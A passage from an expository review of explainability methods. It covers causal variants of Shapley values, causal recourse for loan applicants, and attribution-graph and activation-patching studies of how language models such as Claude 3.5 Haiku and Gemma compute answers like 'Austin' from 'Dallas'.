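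$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(S)\bigr]$$

They average these changes with the usual Shapley weights.

With no context, breakfast tells you nothing about diabetes, so the change is 0, as before. When glucose is the context, we treat it as if a doctor had forced the patient's level to 130 with a drip. The level now depends on the drip instead of breakfast or diabetes, so we remove both arrows into glucose from the graph. Because the drip explains the level, finding out what she ate tells you nothing about whether she has diabetes. This change is therefore 0 instead of −18, and breakfast's score, the average of the two changes, is 0.

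Glucose keeps its score of −6. Its only possible context is breakfast, which has no arrows into it, so setting breakfast from outside gives the same result as observing it. The scores now add up to −6, although the probability of diabetes fell by 15 points. Martin and Haufe accept that their scores, unlike ordinary Shapley values, generally don't add up to the total change.

Martin and Haufe object to scoring each variable alone, which would be simpler and would also give breakfast a zero, because some variables are informative only in combination. For example, if the outcome is whether two coin tosses match, neither toss predicts it alone, but together they determine it.

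Another test of the correction used an invented example in which a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and both diabetes and BMI affect two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective, and the correction reversed this. A further test used real data on eight proteins to predict the level of one, PKA, from the others. Considered alone, high levels of another protein, PKC, went with slightly higher PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative, and the correction restored the slight positive association. This result depends on a causal graph from earlier research, so it is only as reliable as that graph.

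The method's biggest limitation is that it needs a graph. Martin and Haufe also assume that no hidden variable affects two variables in the graph, which they admit is usually an oversimplification. The calculation requires two fitted models for every variable in every context, and the number of contexts doubles with each extra input. This would be impractical for a bank with hundreds of inputs unless it used approximations, which Martin and Haufe did not test.

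Even a corrected score isn't a causal rationale. Martin and Haufe intervene on the context but only observe the variable they are scoring. If they also intervened on glucose, it would score zero, because raising someone's glucose doesn't give them diabetes in this example. Glucose gets a nonzero score because it is an effect of diabetes. Similarly, savings could get a nonzero score under cc-Shapley even if savers repaid only because they had steady work. The causal rationale is in the graph, which someone has to draw before calculating the scores.

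### Evidence from outside the model

A model can predict well even when nobody has shown how it relates to the world. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence linking a model to the phenomenon it is about. She argues that link uncertainty limits what people can learn from a model more than the model's complexity does.

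Her main example is a 1971 simulation by Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are segregated. You place two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and move any coin with more than 70% of its neighbours of the other kind to the nearest empty square. You repeat this until no coin needs to move, and the coins end up in separate clusters. Schelling showed how people's individual preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation.

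A how-actually explanation of a real city would also need evidence that such preferences influence where its residents move. Researchers found limited evidence of this about twenty years later. If they had found that institutional racism caused all segregation, Schelling's model would not have explained it, even though the model's rules would have been the same and just as easy to follow.

Sullivan applies this to Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. In tests on 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, its predictions were more accurate than those of competing models. One of its developers admitted they didn't know how it worked. Sullivan thinks it still explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past records. It doesn't explain why a particular marker in the records is associated with a disease, which she blames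 mainly on missing evidence about the disease, not on the network's opacity. She still wants developers to know enough about a model to check that it isn't relying on a proxy, such as the snow behind the wolves.

Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that people's poor grasp of neural networks does limit what they can understand by using them. They accept Sullivan's claim for a weak notion of understanding, but not for a stronger one that involves being able to explain the phenomenon. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, challenges Sullivan on different grounds, treating machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without representing the mechanism behind them.

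Räz and Beisbart's objection matters for anyone who has to say why an input influenced a prediction. Doctors could explain the pneumonia model's low risk scores for asthma patients only because they knew that the model had linked asthma with survival. Someone who doesn't know which patterns a network uses can't know which links to look for evidence about. But Sullivan is right that understanding the model isn't enough. A model that just outputs an applicant's savings is as transparent as a model can be, but the bank would still need outside evidence to explain to the applicant how savings relate to repayment.

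## How can an explanation show the causal route from an input to an outcome?

A causal graph can bring outside evidence into an explanation. If a bank knows that higher income leads people to save more, it can draw an arrow from income to savings and calculate how much of a loan applicant's score comes from income's effect on savings. Most methods that do this use graphs that connect the inputs to one another and end at the model's prediction, so they can show that income affects the prediction through savings, but not that savings help people repay.

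### Revealing causes first

Ordinary Shapley values average over every order in which the inputs could become known, including orders where an effect comes before its cause. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user weight the orders instead:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(B_\pi\cup\{i\})-v(B_\pi)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order in which to reveal the inputs, $w(\pi)$ is its weight, and $B_\pi$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in that order. The weights add up to 1, and equal weights give ordinary Shapley values. Frye and colleagues give equal weight to every order in which known causes precede their effects, and no weight to the rest, to bring out root causes. They fill in the missing inputs by conditioning.

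The scores still add up to the prediction minus the average, but two inputs that carry the same information can now get different scores. Frye and colleagues think this is an advantage, because if one input fully determines another, you might want to give all the credit to the cause.

In the earlier example, the model outputs savings, income and savings are always equal, and the applicant has 1 for both. If income causes savings, you always reveal her income first. Since her income already tells you her savings, income gets 1/2 and savings get 0, although the model uses only savings. This is backwards as a description of the program, and makes sense only as an explanation of where her good score originally came from.

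Frye and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They revealed age, sex, native country and race before the eight other inputs, which included education and marital status. They averaged the scores over many people to see how much each input contributed to the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the accuracy. This is a sizeable contribution because the model was right 85% of the time, only nine percentage points more than the 76% from always guessing the lower income. Sex scored so highly because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which help to predict income. But the score is a single number, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came through each of these inputs.

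You can also reveal the inputs in reverse order to test whether one of them affects the outcome by some other route. Frye and colleagues invented two sets of university admissions data. In the first, 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because women mostly applied to the more competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from referrals that the data didn't record, and the figures were 64% and 36%. Although the admission rates were similar, when the researchers revealed department before gender, gender scored about zero in the first case but not in the second. This test detects discrimination only if you accept that choice of department is a fair route. Someone who thought the university had steered women towards the competitive department would not accept that.

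### Setting an input in the world

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the orders and changes how it fills in the missing inputs. It uses the same do-formula as Janzing and colleagues, but here the formula stands for setting the real quantities rather than the numbers in the program, so the effects of those quantities change too.

Suppose income causes savings. If you give the applicant a high income, her savings become high too, so each input gets 1/4, as under conditioning. Suppose instead that savings cause income, perhaps because they pay for training. Giving her a high income then leaves her savings as uncertain as before, so income gets 0 and savings get 1/2, as when you set only the numbers in the program.

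Heskes and colleagues worked through four such graphs for a general linear model. For the loan example, they give these scores:

| What links income and savings | Asymmetric: income | Asymmetric: savings | Causal: income | Causal: savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income affects savings | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Savings affect income | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A hidden common cause affects both | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
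| Each affects the other | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All four rows use the same model, applicant and bank records. An applicant who reads only "income: 0, savings: 1/2" can't tell whether savings affect income or steady work affects both, so she needs to see the graph to know what the scores mean.

The third row shows a fault in the asymmetric scores. Because neither input causes the other, Frye and colleagues' method uses both orders and reverts to ordinary conditioning. It then credits income for savings that income did not cause.

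Causal Shapley values also split into two parts. The direct part is the change in expected output when you enter the applicant's income into the model but leave the inputs you haven't yet revealed as they were. The indirect part is the further change when those inputs respond to her income. In the first row of the table, the 1/4 for income is entirely indirect and the 1/4 for savings is entirely direct. The applicant can see from this split that the model doesn't use her income itself.

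Heskes and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, which were both about 13°C, cold for October but warm for December. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Scores computed by setting numbers in the program explained both days almost identically, mostly by temperature. Asymmetric scores mostly credited the season, while causal Shapley values credited both season and temperature and explained the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues prefer this last result because, according to psychologists, people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. They didn't test whether readers preferred it.

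In their conclusion, they go too far in describing each score as an estimate of "the total effect of that feature on the target". They derived the scores for the model's prediction, so if the model had learned an exaggerated effect of temperature, the indirect part of the season's score would be exaggerated too.

### Knowing only part of the graph

A bank with hundreds of inputs could hardly specify every causal link between them. Both methods can work with a partial order, in which the user sorts the inputs into groups and says which groups come first causally. For causal Shapley values, the user also has to say why the inputs within each group are correlated. Setting one input changes the others in its group if they affect each other, but not if they are correlated only because of a hidden common cause.

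In the bike example, Heskes and colleagues put the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. They treated the weather variables as affecting each other because they didn't know how to represent the relations between temperature, wind and humidity. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, offers both kinds of score and takes the same information from the user.

The same framework connects these methods to the older dispute over missing inputs. If all the inputs are in one group, causal Shapley values equal the scores from intervening on the program when the inputs share a hidden common cause, and the scores from conditioning when the inputs are assumed to all affect each other. So a developer who treats ordinary SHAP scores as facts about the world in effect assumes that no input affects any other.

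Some mistakes in the graph distort one method's scores more than the other's. For example, a model might have two independent inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and output 1 when they differ. One input alone doesn't help predict the output, so whichever input we reveal second gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/4 when the output is 1. If we add an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second, the world and the model stay the same, but the asymmetric method now always reveals the first input first. The first input's score drops to 0 and the second's rises to 1/2.

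Causal Shapley values stay the same, because setting the first input still has no effect on the second. Heskes and colleagues therefore recommend asymmetric scores mainly when there is a clear order in time. Causal scores can still be wrong, though. When the inputs are strongly correlated, as in the loan example, reversing one arrow in the causal graph changes income's score from 1/4 to 0.

### Putting the credit on the arrows

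*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) objects that both methods give each input a single total. Asymmetric scores can give savings a score of zero even though the model uses them. Causal Shapley values divide the credit for savings between savings and income, so an input can look less important just because its cause is also in the graph. *Shapley Flow* scores the graph's arrows instead of the inputs.

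Shapley Flow compares the case you want to explain with another case, called the background. Every variable starts at its background value. You follow one arrow out of a starting variable, update the variable it points to, and continue until you reach the model's prediction. You then credit the change in the prediction to every arrow on that path. You repeat this for each remaining path, keeping the earlier updates. You then average each arrow's credit over all the orders in which you could have taken the arrows out of each variable.

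In the loan example, suppose income causes savings and we compare the applicant with other applicants chosen at random. Half of them have 0 for both inputs and half have 1 for both, so the average difference in output is 1/2. The arrow from income to savings and the arrow from savings to the prediction each get a credit of 1/2, while the arrow directly from income to the prediction gets 0. If savings cause income instead, only the arrow from savings to the prediction gets any credit.

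Shapley Flow is the clearest of the three methods for separating the model from the world. The arrows into the prediction describe what the program does with its inputs, and the arrows between inputs describe how one quantity affects another outside the program. The credit entering a variable equals the credit leaving it, so the reader can trace credit through the whole graph. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery from the season, rain, a sprinkler and whether the pavement is wet. The model uses only the last two directly. Intervening on the program gives the season no credit, while asymmetric scores give it all the credit. Shapley Flow shows the season's influence passing through the rain and the sprinkler.

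Another test used a survival model trained on a US health survey of 9,932 people, in which higher outputs meant an earlier death. It compared a 40-year-old with a background case aged 35. Intervening on the program gave age a score of 0.10. The asymmetric method gave it 0.16, because age also has an indirect effect through blood pressure. Conditioning gave it −0.26, as if being older protected people, because the person's magnesium level was typical of someone over 40. Once the magnesium level is known, learning that the person is only 40 lowers the expected risk.

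The same case shows how much the scores depend on the choices of whoever draws the graph. Wang and colleagues added a variable called "blood protein" to group serum protein with a related measurement. Serum protein scored −0.09 when they intervened on the program. Its asymmetric score was 0, while "blood protein", which nobody had measured, scored −0.08.

Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph, and Wang and colleagues call theirs an oversimplification meant only for illustration. When they tested the method on linear models, it recovered the direct and indirect effects without error. But they calculated the true effects from the same graph, so the test could not have revealed a wrong arrow in it.

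### Where the arrows come from

Some arrows come from the order of events. Age comes before education, and the season affects the weather but not the other way round. Frye and colleagues applied this idea to one-second brain recordings, revealing the 178 measurements in time order. After the first 25, the scores fell to about a hundredth of their earlier size, so the later measurements added little. The first 25 may not have been special, though, because a seizure usually lasts much longer than a second and any other stretch of the recording might have served as well.

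Other arrows come from experts in the field. Frye and colleagues advise users to include causal information only after an expert has checked it, because a wrong relationship would cancel the method's benefit.

A third option is causal discovery, which uses statistical tests to infer a graph from data. The PC algorithm, a widely used method, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes the link between two variables if they are unrelated, or if they become unrelated after controlling for some of the others. Then it looks for colliders and uses them to work out the direction of some arrows.

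For example, breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, so PC removes the link between them, but both stay linked to blood glucose. If glucose caused both, or came between them in a chain, breakfast and diabetes would be correlated until you controlled for glucose. They are uncorrelated even without that control, so both arrows must point to glucose.

With data on only income and savings, PC would keep the link between them but could not determine its direction, because either direction could produce the same records. PC assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so it also could not discover that steady work explains the link if the bank had no data on work. Frye and colleagues also note that discovery methods vary widely in performance.

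### Learning the graph automatically

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, combine causal discovery with Shapley values so that nobody has to draw the graph. They run PC on the inputs and the real outcome, then estimate the strength of each arrow with a method called IDA. PC often leaves some arrows without a direction, so IDA considers the different graphs that fit and uses regression to estimate the strengths in each one. Causal SHAP takes the average for each arrow, multiplies the strengths along every path from an input to the outcome, and adds up the paths. The result is the input's total causal effect, $W_i$, and its share of all the effects is

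$$\gamma_i=\frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j|W_j|}$$

Ng and colleagues fill in the missing inputs according to the graph, then multiply each input's Shapley value by this share. They rescale the resulting scores to add up to the prediction minus the average.

The first test of Causal SHAP used invented data in which smoking and stress both raised the risk of lung cancer and made people drink more coffee, but coffee had no effect on cancer. The PC algorithm recovered the correct causal graph. A standard version of SHAP gave coffee an attribution score of 1.95, while Causal SHAP gave it exactly 0.

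Coffee's score of zero describes what causes lung cancer rather than how the model predicts it. An input gets 0 whenever the graph has no path from it to the outcome, however heavily the model relies on it. If a model uses coffee to predict cancer, which would be sensible when coffee is a sign of smoking, an explanation that leaves coffee out is unfaithful to the model. A developer relying on that explanation would also miss the kind of proxy they most need to find.

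The way Ng and colleagues measured accuracy doesn't help with this problem. Their correct scores came from applying SHAP to only those inputs that directly cause the outcome. Causal SHAP matched these closely, with 5.35 for smoking against 5.22, and 0.26 for stress against 0.25. This shows that it can approximate the scores you would get if coffee were not an input at all. (They report the overall gap as a root mean squared error of 0.0167, but this is actually the sum of the squared errors. Most of the figures for the other methods have the same problem, and correcting it doesn't stop Causal SHAP from coming first.)

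In the second test, diet and sleep affected body mass index, which in turn affected both mental health and heart disease. Causal SHAP correctly gave mental health no causal credit. It was less accurate about the indirect causes, giving sleep a score of 2.24 when the reference score was 3.64.

Ng and colleagues also used real data on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, where the true graph is unknown. They added inputs one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how well the model could tell patients with the disease from those without it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP averaged 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 for colorectal cancer. The next best methods averaged 0.8589 and 0.6263. These differences are much smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were about 0.02. Methods can also do well on this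 test by finding useful predictors, whether or not those predictors are causes.

The rescaling also means that an input's score can fall when its contribution stays the same or grows. SHAP rules this out, and Ng and colleagues claim that their final scores do too. Suppose two independent inputs have causal shares of 0.2 and 0.8, and each adds 1 to the prediction. After rescaling, the first scores 0.4. If the second input adds 2 in a new model and the first still adds 1, the first input's score drops to 0.33.

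An error in the graph could do more harm here than in the other methods. If PC missed the arrow from smoking to lung cancer, smoking would score 0, and the rescaling would give stress all 5.6 points that the two now share. An extra arrow from coffee to cancer would give coffee credit as a cause. Ng and colleagues didn't test either kind of error. They plan to combine several possible graphs and to use a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden variables.

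### Advice that follows the route

Causal graphs matter most when someone intends to act on an explanation. Recourse means the actions a person can take to get a better decision. Early methods took these actions directly from the changes in a counterfactual explanation. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this ignores the other changes those actions would cause.

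In their example, a bank adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance and lends if the total reaches $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives a total of $200,000. A counterfactual explanation might tell her that she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary. Then a salary of $85,000 would be enough, because her balance would rise by $3,000 to $28,000, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is exactly $225,000. That is a raise of 13%, compared with the 33% in the counterfactual explanation. (Karimi and colleagues give the first figure as 14%.)

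Karimi and colleagues calculate the effects of an action with a structural causal model, which is a causal graph with an equation for each variable. Here the applicant's balance is 0.3 times her salary plus a personal amount that covers everything else. First, you find her personal amount by subtracting 0.3 times her actual salary ($22,500) from her actual balance ($25,000), which leaves $2,500. Second, you set her salary to $85,000. Third, you calculate her new balance from the equation, keeping the personal amount fixed. Karimi and colleagues then search for the action that changes the decision with the least effort, taking these knock-on effects into account.

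Here the counterfactual explanation only recommends more change than necessary. In other cases, following it might not work at all. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who learn that a rice paddy at a higher altitude would have had a better yield. If they move uphill, the temperature also falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres, which could cancel the improvement. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the inputs listed in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the case it describes only if those inputs don't affect any others.

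The graph also helps to distinguish features people can change directly from those that change only through other features. Nobody can directly raise their credit score, but it may go up when they save more. Some actions preserve the usual connections between features, while others break them. If the applicant borrows from her family, her balance rises but she can keep saving from her salary, so salary and balance remain connected. A farmer who builds a heated greenhouse breaks the connection between altitude and temperature.

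Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit records. A 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model rated him as a risk. Following the counterfactual explanation would have meant waiting until he was 38. Their method's recommendation was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected people, the actions from counterfactual explanations took on average 39% more effort than those from their method for one type of model and 65% more for another. These comparisons assume that the equations they fitted to the data were true. No applicant followed the advice, and the aim was only to change the model's output, so the results don't show whether the man would have become more likely to repay.

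If the equations are wrong, the applicant could get her raise to $85,000 and still be refused. Her total would be only $210,000 if her balance stayed at $25,000. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations. They propose two ways to find actions that will probably work when only the graph is known. One averages over many equations that could fit the data, and the other estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. A salary of $85,000 is predicted to take her exactly to the cut-off, so she would fail if she saved even slightly less than expected. To give reliable advice, the bank would have to recommend a larger raise.

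## How can the computation inside a neural network be traced from input to output?

The methods described so far treat everything between a model's inputs and its output as one step. That works for a formula with two inputs, but a neural network passes its inputs through many layers of intermediate calculations. Researchers can examine and change those calculations to trace how the network gets from input to output.

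Much of this research is on language models, which are neural networks that predict the next word of a text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An attribution could show that "Dallas" influenced the answer, but not whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or just repeats a sentence it memorised in training.

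A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. Each layer updates these lists using attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per token. You can picture its work as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, where each cell is one internal state.

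### Copying one internal state into another run

Activation patching tests whether a cell matters by replacing it with the same cell from a run on a different prompt. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma a prompt asking for the capital of Russia, and it answered "Moscow". They ran the same prompt with "Japan" in place of "Russia" and saved the internal states. Then they reran the Russia prompt, replaced the cell for "Russia" at one layer with the saved cell for "Japan", and let the network calculate the rest. The answer changed to "Tokyo" when they did this at any layer up to the 21st. From layer 22 on, it stayed "Moscow" because information about the country had already reached later tokens.

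The effect of a patch is

$$\text{effect}=m\bigl(x;\,do(h=h(x'))\bigr)-m(x)$$

Here $x$ is the Russia prompt, $x'$ is the Japan prompt, $h$ is the chosen internal state, and $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the probability of "Tokyo". This is causal evidence about the model because the researchers changed only $h$ between the two runs of the Russia prompt. Intervening on a model is much easier than changing a borrower's savings, since anyone with access to the program can rerun it and keep everything else the same.

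Reading an internal state is weaker evidence than changing it. Zahedi and colleagues' software can decode a cell into words. On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" appears both at the token "Dallas" and at the last token before the answer. When they replaced the part of the "Dallas" cell that decodes as Texas with the equivalent for California, the model's answer changed from "Austin" (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%). On a larger set of questions about cities and capitals, swaps at the city's name could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. At the last token, they found that the model did not use the internal state at all, although it was readable there.

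A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. On prompts about antonyms, swapping only the decoded part of a word hardly ever worked, but copying the whole cell worked 80% of the time, so the word was in the cell and the decoding method had missed it. But copying a whole cell also moves everything else the model has gathered at that token, so it shows where the important information is but not which part of the cell matters.

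### Mapping the steps on one prompt

With patching, someone has to choose which cells to test. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead draw an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the steps that lead to one output on one prompt. The obvious units for such a diagram are the network's own neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using units that are easier to interpret. They call these units features. (Elsewhere in explainable AI, a feature is an input to the model, but these are internal.)

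Training penalises both imitation errors and having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active per token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLPs. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was very confident. That isn't close enough to explain a particular answer, so they adjust the replacement for each prompt. They add error terms that make up the difference between the two models, and they hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly, but only on that prompt,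 as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

The arrows in the graph run from input tokens, features and error terms to later features and the output. The weight of the arrow from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ on this prompt. Adding up the arrows into a feature gives its total input, which determines how active it becomes.

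Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. To measure a feature's influence, they rescale the arrows leading into each point so that their sizes add up to 1. They then multiply the arrows along each path from the feature to the output and add up the results. They keep only the most influential points and arrows, which typically cuts the number of points to a tenth and leaves the graph explaining about 20% less of the model's behaviour. People then label each remaining feature by reading examples of text that activate it, and group similar features together.

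### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the Dallas prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their graph, "Dallas" activates a group of features they labelled "Texas", and "capital" activates a group they labelled "say a capital". Both groups activate "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut around this two-step path, with arrows directly from the "Dallas" features to "Austin".

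The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing the activity of each group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital.

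To swap the state, they drew a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that wasn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because such features fit less naturally into this path.

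The swap is good evidence that a Texas step helps produce the answer. Its result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas. But the swap doesn't show how much the two-step path and the shortcut each contribute to the normal answer, because a strong enough intervention on one path can override the other.

The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes the tests more convincing. But they typically tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Their technique also holds activity fixed up to the chosen layer, so some of the effects on earlier features were guaranteed to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

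### Gaps in the graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model did.

Some of what is missing is in the error terms, which have arrows going out but none coming in, so a path that reaches one stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a request for malicious software that was typed with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every point on the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

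Attention is a bigger problem because the method fixes the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model picked out that word. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these.

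The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. For example, the model has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model confidently made up a fact about someone, you would need to know why those features were off.

The labels depend on human judgement and are easy to get wrong. The researchers found a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They first took it to represent any sum ending in 5, based on examples of text alone. They corrected the label by checking every two-digit addition, but nobody can check every relevant input for features about refusals or unfamiliar names. They also grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

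Finally, the replacement model may reach the same result as the original by different steps. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the changes have the same direction). The differences then grew from layer to layer, so a path with several steps is less certain than a single arrow.

### Explaining attention

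Anthropic researchers soon filled part of the gap in attention. An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score that determines how much information moves between them, and it calculates the score from the internal states of both tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break both states into features, so that the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

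$$\text{score}\approx\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\;v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,u_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ at the receiving token, $b_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ at the source token, $v_i$ and $u_j$ are the directions of those features in the internal states, and $W_{QK}$ is one of the head's matrices. The full sum also has terms for a constant and for the part of each state that the features don't capture.

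In the Aunt Sally example, one set of attention heads marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt by linking it to the title before it. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names of aunts and uncles, including "Sally". Removing the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from what these heads used at "Sally" made the model predict generic aunt names instead. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer.

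This is a real improvement, but to achieve it Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with a different decomposition whose steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the resulting arrows may hold only for the exact prompt. The method also explains the score of only one pair of tokens. Attention depends on how that score compares with many others, and people still have to search by hand for why the other tokens scored lower. In February 2026, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues still wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

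Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that switches off most attention links. Accounting for 90% of the attribution on a set of simple tasks took 16.1 times fewer token pairs in the retrained model than in the original GPT-2. The simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, so it helps only if people use that model instead of the original.

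### Are the features really steps in the model?

If a transcoder only approximates the model, it might be better to do without one. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced paths through the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They found 257 influential neurons for the Dallas question and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

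Although this result comes from a different model, it makes the Texas step less likely to be a by-product of the transcoder. People chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so the match between the groups is weaker evidence than the changes in the model's answers.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many features in 13 published transcoders are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers, these copies account for around half of all feature activity. The other features varied more between training runs with different random starts, and they poorly matched how the original MLP responds to small changes in its input. If a feature appears in one training run but not the next, it is doubtful that it represents a step in the model's computation.

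But transcoders did better than neurons when Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never were. So transcoder features may be easier for people to name, while neurons give a more faithful account of what the model computes. An explanation built from transcoder features could therefore be more plausible but less accurate than one built from neurons.

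Better transcoders don't settle whether the original model uses the same paths either. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a gain of 0.04 in the replacement score, the share of influence from input to output that avoids error terms. A higher score means fewer gaps in the graph, but the added paths are still paths in the replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement to a model organism in biology. Findings about a mouse apply to humans only where the two are alike, and matching outputs can't establish that the replacement and the original work alike inside. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a proposed remedy, training the transcoder to respond to small changes as the original does. For now, the strongest evidence for a path is an intervention that changes the original model's answer as the graph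 predicts.

Researchers have also tried to automate this labelling. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically, and *ADAG* (2026), from the same team as the neuron study, generates descriptions of the groups. A relevant-sounding label does not guarantee that changing the group will affect the answer. In ADAG's results on the Dallas prompt, changing a group labelled "state capital names" left the probability of "Austin" at 100%, while changing one labelled "Austin Dallas capital" cut it to 2.6%.

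### A correct path to a false answer

An attribution graph that passes these tests explains why an input mattered in terms of the model's internal computation. Readers can also compare it with the rationales that models write about themselves. But it is not evidence that the connection holds in the world.

After an intervention replaces Texas with California, the model goes from Dallas to California to Sacramento. That path accurately describes what the model computed, but Dallas is not in California. Similarly, if a model had learned from bad data that Dallas was in Oklahoma, its graph could show an equally clear path to Oklahoma City, and every intervention could confirm it. Checking which state Dallas is in requires a source outside the model, such as an atlas.

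The same would be true if a bank used a neural network and traced its refusal from low savings, through a feature labelled "can't cover an emergency", to a high predicted risk. The label is only someone's summary of the cases that activate the feature, even though it sounds like a causal rationale.

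## Where can a domain rationale come from?

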